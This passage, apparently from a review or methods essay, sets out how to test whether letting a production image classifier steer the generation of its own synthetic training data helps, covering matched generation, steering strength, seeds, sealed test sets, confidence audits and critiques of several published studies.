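- **Generation.** The three synthetic sets need the same generator and prompts, and the pictures should join training at the same stages.
- **Steering strength.** Equal guidance weights aren't enough, because different models produce signals on different scales. The team could choose weights that move the pictures equally far from the unsteered ones, for instance by FID, and have people check a sample of the labels in each set.
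- **Repetition.** Each condition needs several runs with different random seeds.

If the other steering model were a second copy of the same network, trained with a different seed, it would share many of the production model's weaknesses, and the two steered sets could give similar results even if targeting works. A network with a different design and similar accuracy would give a clearer contrast. If the pictures it steered helped just as much, the team would have little reason to let the production model steer its own data.

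All four successors should be tested on the same sealed set of real data, with rare and common classes scored separately because an overall score can hide differences between them. On ImageNet-LT, an overall gain of 0.4 points combined a 5.7-point gain on rare classes with small losses on other classes.

The test also needs a random audit of confident predictions. Before training, the team would randomly draw perhaps 1,000 real inputs on which the production model is highly confident and have people label them. After training, the team would run all four successors on these inputs. In the earlier example with three groups of inputs, about 6% of the confident predictions were wrong both before and after steering. An audit of 1,000 inputs would measure that rate with a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points. A separate random sample of each successor's own confident predictions could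 reveal new blind spots, such as the modern trams that the example classifier learned to classify as trains.

Dobhal and Singh came close to this design in their study of camouflaged animals. They compared adding nothing, adding 1,000 randomly chosen synthetic pictures, adding 1,000 synthetic pictures selected by the model's uncertainty, and adding 1,000 real photographs, which showed how much the same amount of real data would have helped. They fixed the number of rounds, so they didn't use a validation set to decide when to add data. They judged the result on one held-out test set and only reported the results on another. These controls make their finding that uncertainty barely beat random choice more convincing.

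*Uncertainty-Aware ControlNet* generates only one synthetic eye scan for each labelled training scan, although it could make many more, so that it can be compared with rival methods on equal numbers of images. The number of images therefore can't explain a lead over those methods. But the rivals transfer the style of one scanner's images to another's, so a lead over them doesn't isolate the effect of uncertainty. The street-scene experiments by Röhrich and colleagues come closer to isolating it because they include random and low-entropy controls.

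Hayden and colleagues use rare trains on the road to motivate Longtail Guidance, and its lead author worked at Cruise, a self-driving company, but none of their accuracy tests uses road scenes. The closest is a dataset of car models, which tests recognition of a car's make, not detection of trains.

Hayden and colleagues advise requiring satisfactory results on non-synthetic data before deployment. This would catch a model that has improved only on generated pictures. But a team could meet the requirement with a validation set it has tuned on for months, or with photographs chosen by the steering signal, because both are non-synthetic. A stricter rule would require a test set that the team does not use until it has fixed its settings, and would include the audit of confident predictions.
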